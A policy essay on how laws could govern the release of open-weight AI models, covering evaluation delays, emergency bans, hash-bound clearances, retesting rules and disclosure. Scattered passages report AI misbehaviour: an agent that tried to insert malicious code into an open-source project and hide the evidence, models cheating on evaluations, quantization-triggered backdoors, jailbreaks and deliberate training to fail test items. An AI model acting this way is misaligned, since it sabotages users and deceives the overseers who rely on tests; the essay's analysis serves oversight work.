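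Suppose the company hosts the model and could prevent 90 percent of the harm by withdrawing it at the first sign of trouble. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the underlying danger were ten times larger, equal to about 184 months of benefit. So a much weaker suspicion justifies delaying an open-weight release than a hosted one. The inputs are invented, and one more month of testing might well not be enough for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

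A delay can also reduce the danger, at least in cybersecurity. Software makers can use the unpublished model to find flaws, then distribute fixes, so a later release does less harm. Delay helps much less in biology, because nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine in 60 days.

The law also has to specify what ends a delay. The most obvious condition is a clean retest. Under a marginal standard, the release of an equally capable open-weight model elsewhere could also end it. A delay meant to allow software repairs could end once the main vendors had distributed their fixes. If the law sets only an end date, the developer can wait until then without changing anything.

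### Powers to bar a release

The most direct American proposal for a bar is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of deployment explicitly included releasing an open-source model.

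The developer would have run an evaluation that the office had designed and sent in the results. The office could then start a review, finish it within 90 days and prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It had to explain any prohibition to the developer. The bill banned deploying a prohibited model and required developers to give notice before deployment, but it did not expressly require them to wait for the office's decision. That gap would have mattered a great deal for open weights. The Secretary of Commerce could have required a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a developer could have given notice and published the weights on the same day.

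The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach, relying on emergency orders. Section 8 of the July 2026 U.S. House text allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including start-ups too small to need an IVO. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights.

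The Secretary may first issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the risk is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The bill sets no limit on renewals, so repeated delays could amount to a bar.

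An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. By default it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It does not bind people who have already downloaded the weights and have no connection with the developer, so an order issued a day after publication will accomplish very little.

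The Secretary would often need more than an adverse finding. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An evaluator might show that a model completes simulated attacks far more often than the limit allows, but not that any one attack would cause that much harm. Hundreds of separate $5 million thefts, for example, would not meet the definition.

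The definition also contains a partial marginal standard. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the model must provide assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that any help GLM-5.3 already gives is publicly available. But a separate exception for public information counts only sources other than foundation models, which suggests that help available from an existing model should not exempt a new one. A court would have to decide between these readings.

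A draft bill that Anthropic is circulating would move the decision to a judge. Nobody had introduced it when the press reported it in October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports, from Politico's copy, that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model. The limits of 50 people and $1 billion are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator that identified such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

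An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects proposals the company made earlier in the year, according to the Mehr News Agency. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. That is a fair reason to look closely at the high threshold, though the bipartisan House bill has the same one. The reports mention release in general, but no special rule for published weights and no ban on publishing while the judge considers the request. For open weights, such a ban would be the most important provision.

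Some proposals would work only for hosted models, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that companies would have to maintain a way to do this, which could include cutting off users.

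Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can instead require the developer to reduce the risk. It may begin with a structured discussion and make the developer's promises binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before release, so the Commission will normally act afterwards. It can order the developer to take down its own copy of the weights, but a recall achieves little once other people have copied them.

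| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover published weights? | Effect of a bad result | Must the developer wait for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pending | Yes, expressly | A risk report | Must take part before deployment |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | No separate rule reported | Release depends on NSA recommendations | Yes, for up to 60 days |
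| 2024 review office bill | Expired | Yes, expressly | Office may prohibit deployment | Not unless regulations say so |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | In committee | Yes, by definition | Secretary may suspend deployment | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced when reported | No separate rule reported | Judge may suspend the model | None reported |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall | No |

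The case for a bar is strongest for capabilities that delay would not make safe. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will be about as dangerous in two months as it is today. Sexton compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and argues that a model that fails its review should not reach the public, but he wants every decision to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

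If the standard for barring a release is loose, as in the 2024 bill, officials can stop one on thin evidence or for political reasons. But if the standard is as demanding as imminent catastrophe, they may never have enough proof to act before the weights are out. A bar also loses much of its purpose once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, yet an agency has little reason to reopen a closed case. The FRONTIER Act addresses this last problem well by requiring a new finding every 90 days.

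### The Fable 5 suspension

The American government has already blocked a model without any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to halt access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and government officials prompted the action.

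Anthropic had no set test to pass during those 18 days. It could ask officials what they wanted, but no statute specified which capability was too dangerous, how long officials could take or what evidence would satisfy them. Sexton argues that the government already has a standing veto over releases in practice, so the question is whether to set rules for it. This seems right about hosted American models.

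The FRONTIER Act would have changed the case considerably. It would require an order to describe the risk, what would end the restriction and any corrective action that would work. Section 8 would also be the only way for any official, including the President, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive issued outside it would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. An administration might still avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as preventing access by foreign military users. Anthropic's draft has a similar exclusivity clause, in which the company has an obvious interest after its experience in June.

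The episode would have gone very differently if Fable 5's weights had been open. Anthropic could switch the model off because customers used it through the company's servers. A complaint about a jailbreak would also have been irrelevant, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get without restriction, so it is unclear whether officials could use such a directive to stop a planned publication.

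### A calendar for one flagged model

Small choices in drafting the rule make a large difference once a developer tries to repair a model. Suppose a developer submits its weights on day 0 and plans to publish on day 30. On day 25, the evaluator reports that the model exceeds the legal limit for hacking. The developer submits a repaired version on day 45. A full retest takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, and ends on day 73.

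| Law | After the flag on day 25 | The repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, if the original clock keeps running | NSA extends its deadline to day 60 | Deemed clearance on day 60, 13 days before the retest ends |
| American AI Security Act, if repaired weights start a new clock | Developer withdraws the first version | NSA deadline on day 75, or day 105 with an extension |
| 2024 review office bill | Office announces a prohibition by day 30 | Second review due by day 135, notice by day 140 |
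| FRONTIER Act | IVO refers the case by day 28 and the Secretary issues a provisional order that day | Order lapses on day 73 at the latest unless a final order replaces it |

MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act leaves unclear whether the review clock keeps running or restarts when a developer submits repaired weights. If it keeps running, developers have an incentive to deliver repairs late. Weights that arrived on day 55 would leave the NSA five days to test them before clearance became automatic. Restarting the clock for each set of weights removes this incentive. The new period could be shorter than the first, perhaps 15 days, because the evaluator already has the cluster, the tests and a good idea of where to look.

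The FRONTIER Act's deadlines can conflict. The developer may ask for a hearing as soon as it receives the provisional order on day 28. The Secretary then has to decide by day 58, and the provisional order lapses on day 65, while the retest is still under way. To keep the weights private after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order based on the original version. After a clean retest on day 73, the developer could apply to have the final order lifted and would get an answer by day 87. This result is tolerable, but it depends on the Secretary acting within three days of the IVO's finding, because the developer may publish until it receives an order and in this example had planned to do so on day 30.

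The 2024 bill has the opposite problem. It gives the office 90 days for a second review even after a simple repair, although the office must put such reviews first in the queue. A model that waits until day 140 may have lost much of its useful life. Some developers would respond by submitting earlier versions for informal testing, which would be good. Others might move their release abroad.

### Remedies short of a full ban

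The 20-day repair in the calendar is optimistic, because quick repairs tend to be weak. In a few days, a developer can fine-tune a model to refuse hacking requests or try to suppress the relevant knowledge, but adversarial fine-tuning will often undo either just as quickly. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, at least for biology, but it means repeating much of the original training and can take months. If a law allows 60 days for everything, developers will mostly make quick repairs.

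Publishing a smaller model is often faster, since developers commonly train several sizes at once. The smaller model may fall below the limit even after adversarial fine-tuning, and it would still serve many of the researchers and small firms that want open weights. It needs its own test, because if the developer trained it on the larger model's answers, it may have learned more of the dangerous skill than expected for its size. The FRONTIER Act sensibly extends an order to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted one, unless the order provides otherwise. The order would not cover a smaller model trained separately on filtered data.

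The developer can also offer the model through its own servers and keep the weights private. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may limit an order to particular "channels of access", so an order could forbid publishing the weights but allow a hosted service. Allowing only hosted access would probably be the right default after most adverse findings, because customers could still use the model, the developer would keep its revenue and its filters, and the decision could be reversed.

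Hosted access prevents the local control and much of the research that open weights allow, though this may be temporary. If published models reach the same level within 4 to 10 months, a marginal standard would then let the developer publish. The law should let the developer request a new comparison without repeating the whole evaluation.

A middle option is to share the weights only with a limited group, such as universities and security firms that agree to guard them. This gives researchers more access than a hosted service can. But Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after being shared this way. Every recipient of a model with a serious adverse finding would therefore need to protect it as well as the evaluator does, which few universities could do.

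### Appeals and penalties

Developers need a way to challenge a mistaken finding, and the best form of appeal is probably another test. Under the 2024 bill, a developer could ask for a new review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to decide. The FRONTIER Act offers a faster hearing where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but an officer the Secretary chooses may conduct the hearing. Neither bill expressly requires an independent lab to rerun the disputed tests.

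The FRONTIER Act hearing is also hard to combine with classified testing, because the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, with no exception for secrets. The government would have to either give security clearances to some of the developer's staff or base its case only on unclassified tests.

No court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. That rule is harsh on a developer that turns out to be right, but if filing a lawsuit automatically lifted the order, the developer could publish the weights the same day, and a later ruling for the government could not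 undo the release.

Under these procedures, a developer can contest a mistaken adverse finding, but nobody has a clear right to contest a mistaken clearance, which is the error that can't be undone once the weights are released. A statute could let a second evaluator or a government institute demand a further review within, say, five days of a clearance. Outsiders such as competitors shouldn't have that right, because competitors would use it to delay each other's releases.

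Penalties need similar adjustment. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Wilful violation can also bring up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The 2024 bill had the same maximum prison term and fines of up to $1 million a day, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day.

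Daily fines suit a company that keeps running a forbidden service, but a developer that publishes weights does all the harm on the first day. If it takes the file down the next morning, it could argue that it owes only one day's fine of $10 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that makes $5 billion a year. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe up to $150 million. An American law could set a similar lump sum for unlawful publication. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent, because it punishes the people who make the decision and the company cannot serve the sentence for them.

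### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that stops a developer from publishing weights may be a prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts there are very hostile to prior restraints. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. An evaluator can show that the damage would be irreparable, but can rarely show that it is certain to happen.

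Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that a licensing rule for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

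One reply is that nobody reads weights this way. A person can't get an opinion from reading a trillion numbers, and people download weights mostly to run them. This supports Alan Rozenshtein's view that there is no general right to publish them. Defenders of open weights can answer that researchers do study weights and share them to communicate results. Both descriptions fit some users, and a judge may not want to decide a file's constitutional status based on what most people do with it.

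Another reply is that weights are partly speech, but the law would regulate what they do. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech, but held that the government could regulate its function if it had a substantial interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that restricted weights because they help people attack computers would have a reasonable chance of passing this test. Its chances would be better if it exempted smaller models and written research, and much worse if officials could also object to the political views in a model's output.

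The case with the closest facts dates from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, partly because a mistake could not be reversed. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The judge's decision supports a temporary halt when the possible harm is catastrophic. The case's end shows that the justification for a halt disappears quickly once the same material is available elsewhere, which is a legal reason to prefer a marginal standard.

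Even if courts treated the duty as a prior restraint, it might survive with careful procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor could hold back speech only for a short, fixed period before judicial review, that the court had to decide promptly, and that the censor had to go to court and prove its case. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements best because the government has to go to the judge. The FRONTIER Act fits them less well because a provisional order can last 45 days and the developer has to sue. Deemed clearance helps a law pass this test by limiting the delay, but it weakens the law's protection against a dangerous release.

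A statute could make an adverse finding automatically halt publication of the model's weights for ten days. The halt would then end unless the government had asked a judge to extend it. The judge would have to rule within a further two weeks, and the weights would stay private until then, though the developer could still offer a hosted version. A judge without technical training might find two weeks very short, so the court should be able to appoint its own expert and have a disputed test repeated.

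## Keeping the clearance tied to the published weights

If the evaluator finds nothing above the legal limit, the developer gets clearance to publish a specific set of weights. The clearance protects the public only if the developer publishes those weights and not a later version. Developers often keep changing their models until shortly before launch, so outside testers may work on a version that is never released.

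### Why the tested version is often not the released one

During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The long first stage of training produces the base model, and fine-tuning can then continue almost until launch because staff keep finding faults to fix. Outside testing takes time, and waiting for the final checkpoint would delay the launch, so the developer hands over an earlier one. The tests also lead to changes, since a tester that reports a fault expects the developer to correct it.

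System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe many cases of outside evaluators testing pre-release checkpoints. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and only spot-checked. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later, and gave no formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

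UK AISI's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 also used an early snapshot. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that outside testers sent Anthropic their initial findings, which the company could compare with its own results on the snapshots and final versions. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge whether the difference between the snapshot and the final version matters.

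In 2024, OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of its o1 model, then released a later one that was better at following instructions. OpenAI's *Scope of testing* notes that the base model was the same and concludes that the earlier results still applied. That reasoning would be too weak for an open-weight release. When OpenAI later tested gpt-oss, extra training improved the model's performance in biology even though the base model stayed the same.

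A later checkpoint can also be more capable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. UK AISI reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance, but the second result also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable.

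Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should state which tested versions were identical to the released one. If none was, they should estimate how far the released version's capabilities differ from those of the versions tested. A law on open weights should go further and require the evaluator to run its decisive tests on the final weights. Final versions are sometimes available in time. METR (2026), for example, had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. The developer could still provide an early checkpoint so that the evaluator can set up its cluster and look for the best attacks, then freeze the weights before the decisive tests.

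### How a hash identifies the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer could not swap in other weights unnoticed.

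The procedure would be simple:

1. The evaluator calculates a hash for every file it tested. These include the settings files and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, because both affect how the model behaves.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in the clearance.
3. The regulator adds a digital signature, so that nobody can forge or edit the list.
4. Before opening the download page, the hosting site recalculates the hashes and checks them against the list.

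Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the last step, but customers of a hosted model can't. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model in use is the one described in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. But Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash.

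A rule that relied only on the hash would be too strict. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks a 2 TB model to about 0.5 TB. This may barely change the model's behaviour, but it changes the hash completely. Converting the weights to another file format or repairing a single faulty weight also changes the hash. If every new hash required a new evaluation, an afternoon's conversion work could delay a release by a month.

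To handle format conversion, the evaluator can hash the weight values in a fixed order, regardless of how the file arranges them. The hash then stays the same as long as no value changes. For compression, the developer can submit the program and settings it used, and the evaluator can run them on the cleared weights and check that the output matches the compressed file. This works only if the program gives the same output every time.

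A match proves where the compressed file came from but not that it behaves like the original. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once compressed. Compressed versions therefore need at least a brief check. Users may not know which version they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI disclosed that it served OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, did not disclose its precision.

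### Which changes need a new test

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for hosted models. A large shift in capability or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a changed component, such as a system prompt or a tool, would require disclosure. They present their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open-weight models to future work.

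The scheme needs some adjustment for open weights. Users choose their own prompts and tools, so the developer's choices matter less. Nobody can measure a shift in capability without running a test, so the law also needs a default for each kind of change:

| Change by the developer | Default requirement | When to require more |
|---|---|---|
| New file format, same values | Notice | If any value changes |
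| Compression with a public program | Notice and a brief check | Comparison test if the developer also retrains the model |
| Extra safety training | Comparison test | Full re-evaluation if the test is failed or inconclusive |
| Extra capability training | Full re-evaluation | Comparison test is enough if the training was small and unrelated to the tested risks |
| Longer context | Comparison test on long tasks | Full re-evaluation if scores rise beyond the tolerance |
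| New tools published with the model | Notice | Comparison test if the evaluator had nothing equivalent |
| Smaller distilled version | Its own evaluation, starting with a cheap screen | Full testing if the screen comes near the limit |
| Base model alongside the tuned one | Its own tests before either is published | Full testing if fine-tuning brings out more than in the tuned model |

A model needs a test after extra safety training because a final round meant to reduce harmful answers may also teach it to follow long instructions more reliably, which would help an attacker. Developers shouldn't get an easier test for a change that only makes the model refuse more often, since users can undo it.

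A longer context window lets a model process more text at once. That could matter a lot in hacking, where a model has to use what it found dozens of steps earlier, but evaluators won't see the difference if they only test with short quiz questions.

Base models are easy to overlook because they make poor assistants. They have usually had no refusal training, so a misuser has less to remove. If the base and tuned models perform similarly after the same adversarial fine-tuning, publishing both probably adds little risk. If the base model is better at a dangerous task, the tuned model's clearance is not useful evidence about the base model's risk.

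### Definitions of modification in US bills and EU guidance

The terms in the US bills that sound suited to this problem cover only part of it. In the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act, a "material modification" is a significant change to the developer's written safety framework, not to the weights. A "substantial modification", which covers publishing weights, is a significant deployment change that makes a risk assessment necessary.

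This definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it calls for an assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The definition also concerns how the developer deploys the model, so it is doubtful whether a week of retraining just before launch would count. A new model needs a transparency report anyway, but section 4 doesn't expressly require the tests in that report to have been run on the final weights. The bill counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a distilled model trained with fewer would normally fall outside the reporting duty.

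The wording has already lasted beyond one draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists both terms, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's main duties largely mirrored recent state laws. The American AI Security Act also uses "substantial modifications", but MeriTalk does not report a definition.

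The European Commission's guidelines at least give a number, the one-third of original training compute mentioned earlier. That threshold determines who is legally responsible for a modified model, not whether earlier test results still hold. It would be far too high as a trigger for retesting, because even a million-dollar adversarial fine-tuning run could fall well below it.

The EU code of practice is closer to what a clearance needs. Its signatories agree to update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or access to new tools. But the developer decides whether a change is material. To avoid disputes over that decision, a statute could treat any change to the weights' values as a modification, except changes made by a short list of approved compression programs, and let the regulator keep a table of default requirements like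 the one above.

### A comparison test with a five-point tolerance

In a comparison test, the evaluator checks whether the new version is noticeably more dangerous than the one it fully evaluated. It first gives both versions the same adversarial fine-tuning, because refusals could hide a difference in ability. Then it runs them on the same test items with the same tools.

Suppose the original solves 50 percent of the items. The evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If each version gets different items, it needs about 1,230 for each. Using the same items for both is much more efficient, since the evaluator can ignore the many items that both versions solve or both fail. The number needed is then roughly:

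items = 6.2 × share of items on which the versions disagree ÷ tolerance²

The factor of 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where the two numbers come from the chosen error rates. If the versions disagree on 15 percent of items, the evaluator needs about 370 items (6.2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05²). Halving the tolerance from 5 points to 2.5 would quadruple that to nearly 1,500.

The developer shouldn't pass just because the test detected no rise, since a very small test would rarely detect one. The better rule is that the new version passes only if the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the rise is less than five points. Two invented tests with the same measured rise show the difference:

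| | 300 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new version succeeds | 24 | 40 |
| Only the old version succeeds | 18 | 30 |
| Measured rise | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% upper bound on the rise | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Result | Inconclusive | Pass |

Simulated attacks are harder to compare because a model may take a different route each time. Detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20 to 25 percent would take about 860 runs of each version. The two sets would cost nearly $80,000 at the $46 a run that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. The evaluator could probably use fewer runs by counting how many steps each one completes, not just whether it finishes. The evaluator should also repeat the adversarial fine-tuning several times, since chance differences between training runs could shift the completion rate by more than five percentage points.

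Under a fixed tolerance, a permitted rise of five points could take a new version over a legal limit of 20 percent if the original model's success rate could already be as high as 18 percent. The new version should therefore also have to stay below the limit. Five successive rises of four points each could also pass and add 20 points in total, so the evaluator should always compare the new version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

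Developers may also learn to do well on a fixed set of tests while the model changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they don't expect this to remove the problem.

### Repairs after an adverse finding

When a model has been repaired after failing, the evaluator has to repeat the tests that produced the adverse finding and show that the result is now below the limit. A comparison test is not enough, because a model about as dangerous as the version that failed should not be cleared. The evaluator should also try to undo the repair. For example, if the developer suppressed the model's hacking knowledge, the evaluator should try to train it back in.

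UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testing had confirmed the repair. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. The Decoder attributes this to a configuration issue in the deployed version. To avoid relying on an unverified repair, the evaluator of an open-weight model should confirm the hash and run the repeat tests before giving clearance.

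The rest of the evaluation can be shorter. If the developer repaired only the model's hacking ability and the first version passed in biology, a comparison test in biology is probably enough. The test is still needed because a repair can have side effects and the developer may have made other changes in the same round of training. The developer should submit its training records so the evaluator can see what else changed.

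### When an unused clearance should expire

A developer may get clearance and then delay the release, perhaps until a trade show or a rival's launch. Six months later, the hash of the weights will still match, but the evaluation may be out of date because the tools people use with the model will have improved.

Evaluation results can shift substantially even when the weights don't change. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more parallel computing for each answer. OpenAI generally treats results for one as good evidence about the other, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk.

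A clearance could reasonably expire after 90 days if the developer hasn't published the weights, since expiry has little purpose after publication. A much shorter period would penalize developers for ordinary launch delays, while a year would leave time for several generations of better tools. To renew the clearance, the evaluator would check the hash and use current tools to rerun the tests that came closest to the limit. Renewal might also help the developer under a marginal standard, which compares the model with weights already published, because stronger ones may have appeared in the meantime.

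Better elicitation methods may also appear before the 90 days are up. Suppose the evaluator clears a model at a 10 percent success rate, against a limit of 20 percent, and a month before publication someone releases a free tool that doubles the success rate of similar models. The regulator should be able to suspend the clearance and order a quick retest. The developer should have to report any such method it discovers, since it will often know first.

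The regulator needs a cut-off, or a steady flow of new tools could postpone a release indefinitely. It could stop accepting new methods 14 days before the planned publication date, except for one that clearly takes the model over the limit.

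## Publishing or withholding the results

A clearance has to be partly public, because hosting sites need the list of cleared models' hashes to check files against. The law also has to settle what else is made public. A regulator could publish the fact that a test took place, the verdict, the methods, the scores, and the details of any dangerous behaviour. Each needs its own rule, because the reasons for withholding instructions for making a pathogen don't apply to the name of the lab that ran the test.

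### What each disclosure gives away

Confirming that a test took place creates almost no security risk. It may reveal a launch plan to competitors, but briefly delaying the confirmation prevents this. Without the confirmation, outsiders can't tell whether the developer obeyed the law.

Publishing the verdict matters because customers and hosting sites will act on it. An adverse finding can drive away a developer's investors and help thieves identify whose servers hold weights worth stealing. The risk of theft is a good reason to give the developer a few days to tighten its security before the announcement. Withholding the verdict entirely would add little protection, since people will notice when an expected model isn't released.

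To judge a verdict, scientists need to know the methods, including the attacker's assumed budget, the tools, the number of runs and the legal limit. Little of that would help someone misuse a model, but the test questions need more protection. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the data had to be held out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

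If the law limited how well a model could score, a developer would be tempted to train its model to do badly. Scale found that models typically answer about half of the questions correctly. If a regulator published 60 of the 600 questions and a developer trained such a model to fail all of them, its score would fall from 50 to 45 percent. That five-point drop equals the whole tolerance in the comparison test described earlier. The evaluator should therefore score only unpublished questions. It could still run the published ones to detect this kind of training, because a model that does much worse on them was probably trained to fail them.

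Publishing scores lets other people check whether the verdict follows from the evidence, and it supplies the reference figures needed to apply a marginal standard. But ranking models by their ability to build attacks also helps criminals choose which one to use.

Details of dangerous behaviour are the hardest results to publish safely. Charnock and colleagues warn that deep testing can produce bypass strategies and information about harmful capabilities that would help adversaries if leaked. An evaluator can often report what a model did without publishing its output. MacCarthy recounts how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Readers learn that the model no longer refuses, without learning how to make poliovirus. But they can't tell whether the answer was correct,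 so somebody independent has to see the full record.

### How open weights change the balance

Once a developer publishes a cleared model, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests, so withholding the ordinary scores keeps them secret for perhaps a few weeks. Results from expensive tests stay secret longer. Few outsiders could afford to repeat OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, for example, and a published training recipe would save someone who wants to misuse the model much of the cost of finding one. A regulator can reasonably publish the score from such a test and restrict access to the recipe.

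Repeating the tests also lets others check the evaluator's work. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same model lets others replicate results and prevents developers from reporting only favorable runs. Published weights provide that access permanently, as long as the summary includes the model's hash.

When a model is barred from release, nobody outside the developer can test it, and the evaluator may have deleted its copy, so the official report could be the only public record. Outsiders may discover a mistaken clearance within weeks but never discover a mistaken adverse finding, which gives an evaluator worried about its reputation some reason to fail borderline models. A public report of an adverse finding should therefore give fuller reasons than a report of a clearance, even though more of the underlying material is dangerous. Much of that danger is temporary, and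 there is little reason to withhold the scores once published models have similar capabilities.

### What institutes and developers publish

In 2024, UK AISI reported results for five models under colour names. By 2026 it was naming models, giving their scores and estimating the cost of a run. It also disclosed the July exercise in which models exceeded their permitted scope. According to MacCarthy, one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide the evidence. The institute discloses less about attack methods. The public learned that its experts needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but not what the jailbreak was.

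CAISI has become more secretive about its results. In June 2026, officials told it to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the President's executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The pause was evidently incomplete, because CAISI's assessments of three Chinese models appeared between July and September.

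CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also still publishing methods. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, which is open for public comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Americans can therefore read how their government thinks models should be tested and how some Chinese models performed, but hardly anything recent about how American models performed.

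Developers fill part of the gap with system cards, which can be candid. Published accounts show, for example, that UK AISI could not verify the final fix to GPT-5.5 and that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But the developer decides what to include. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is an overstatement, because governments also test models, but it is close to the truth where a government institute publishes nothing.

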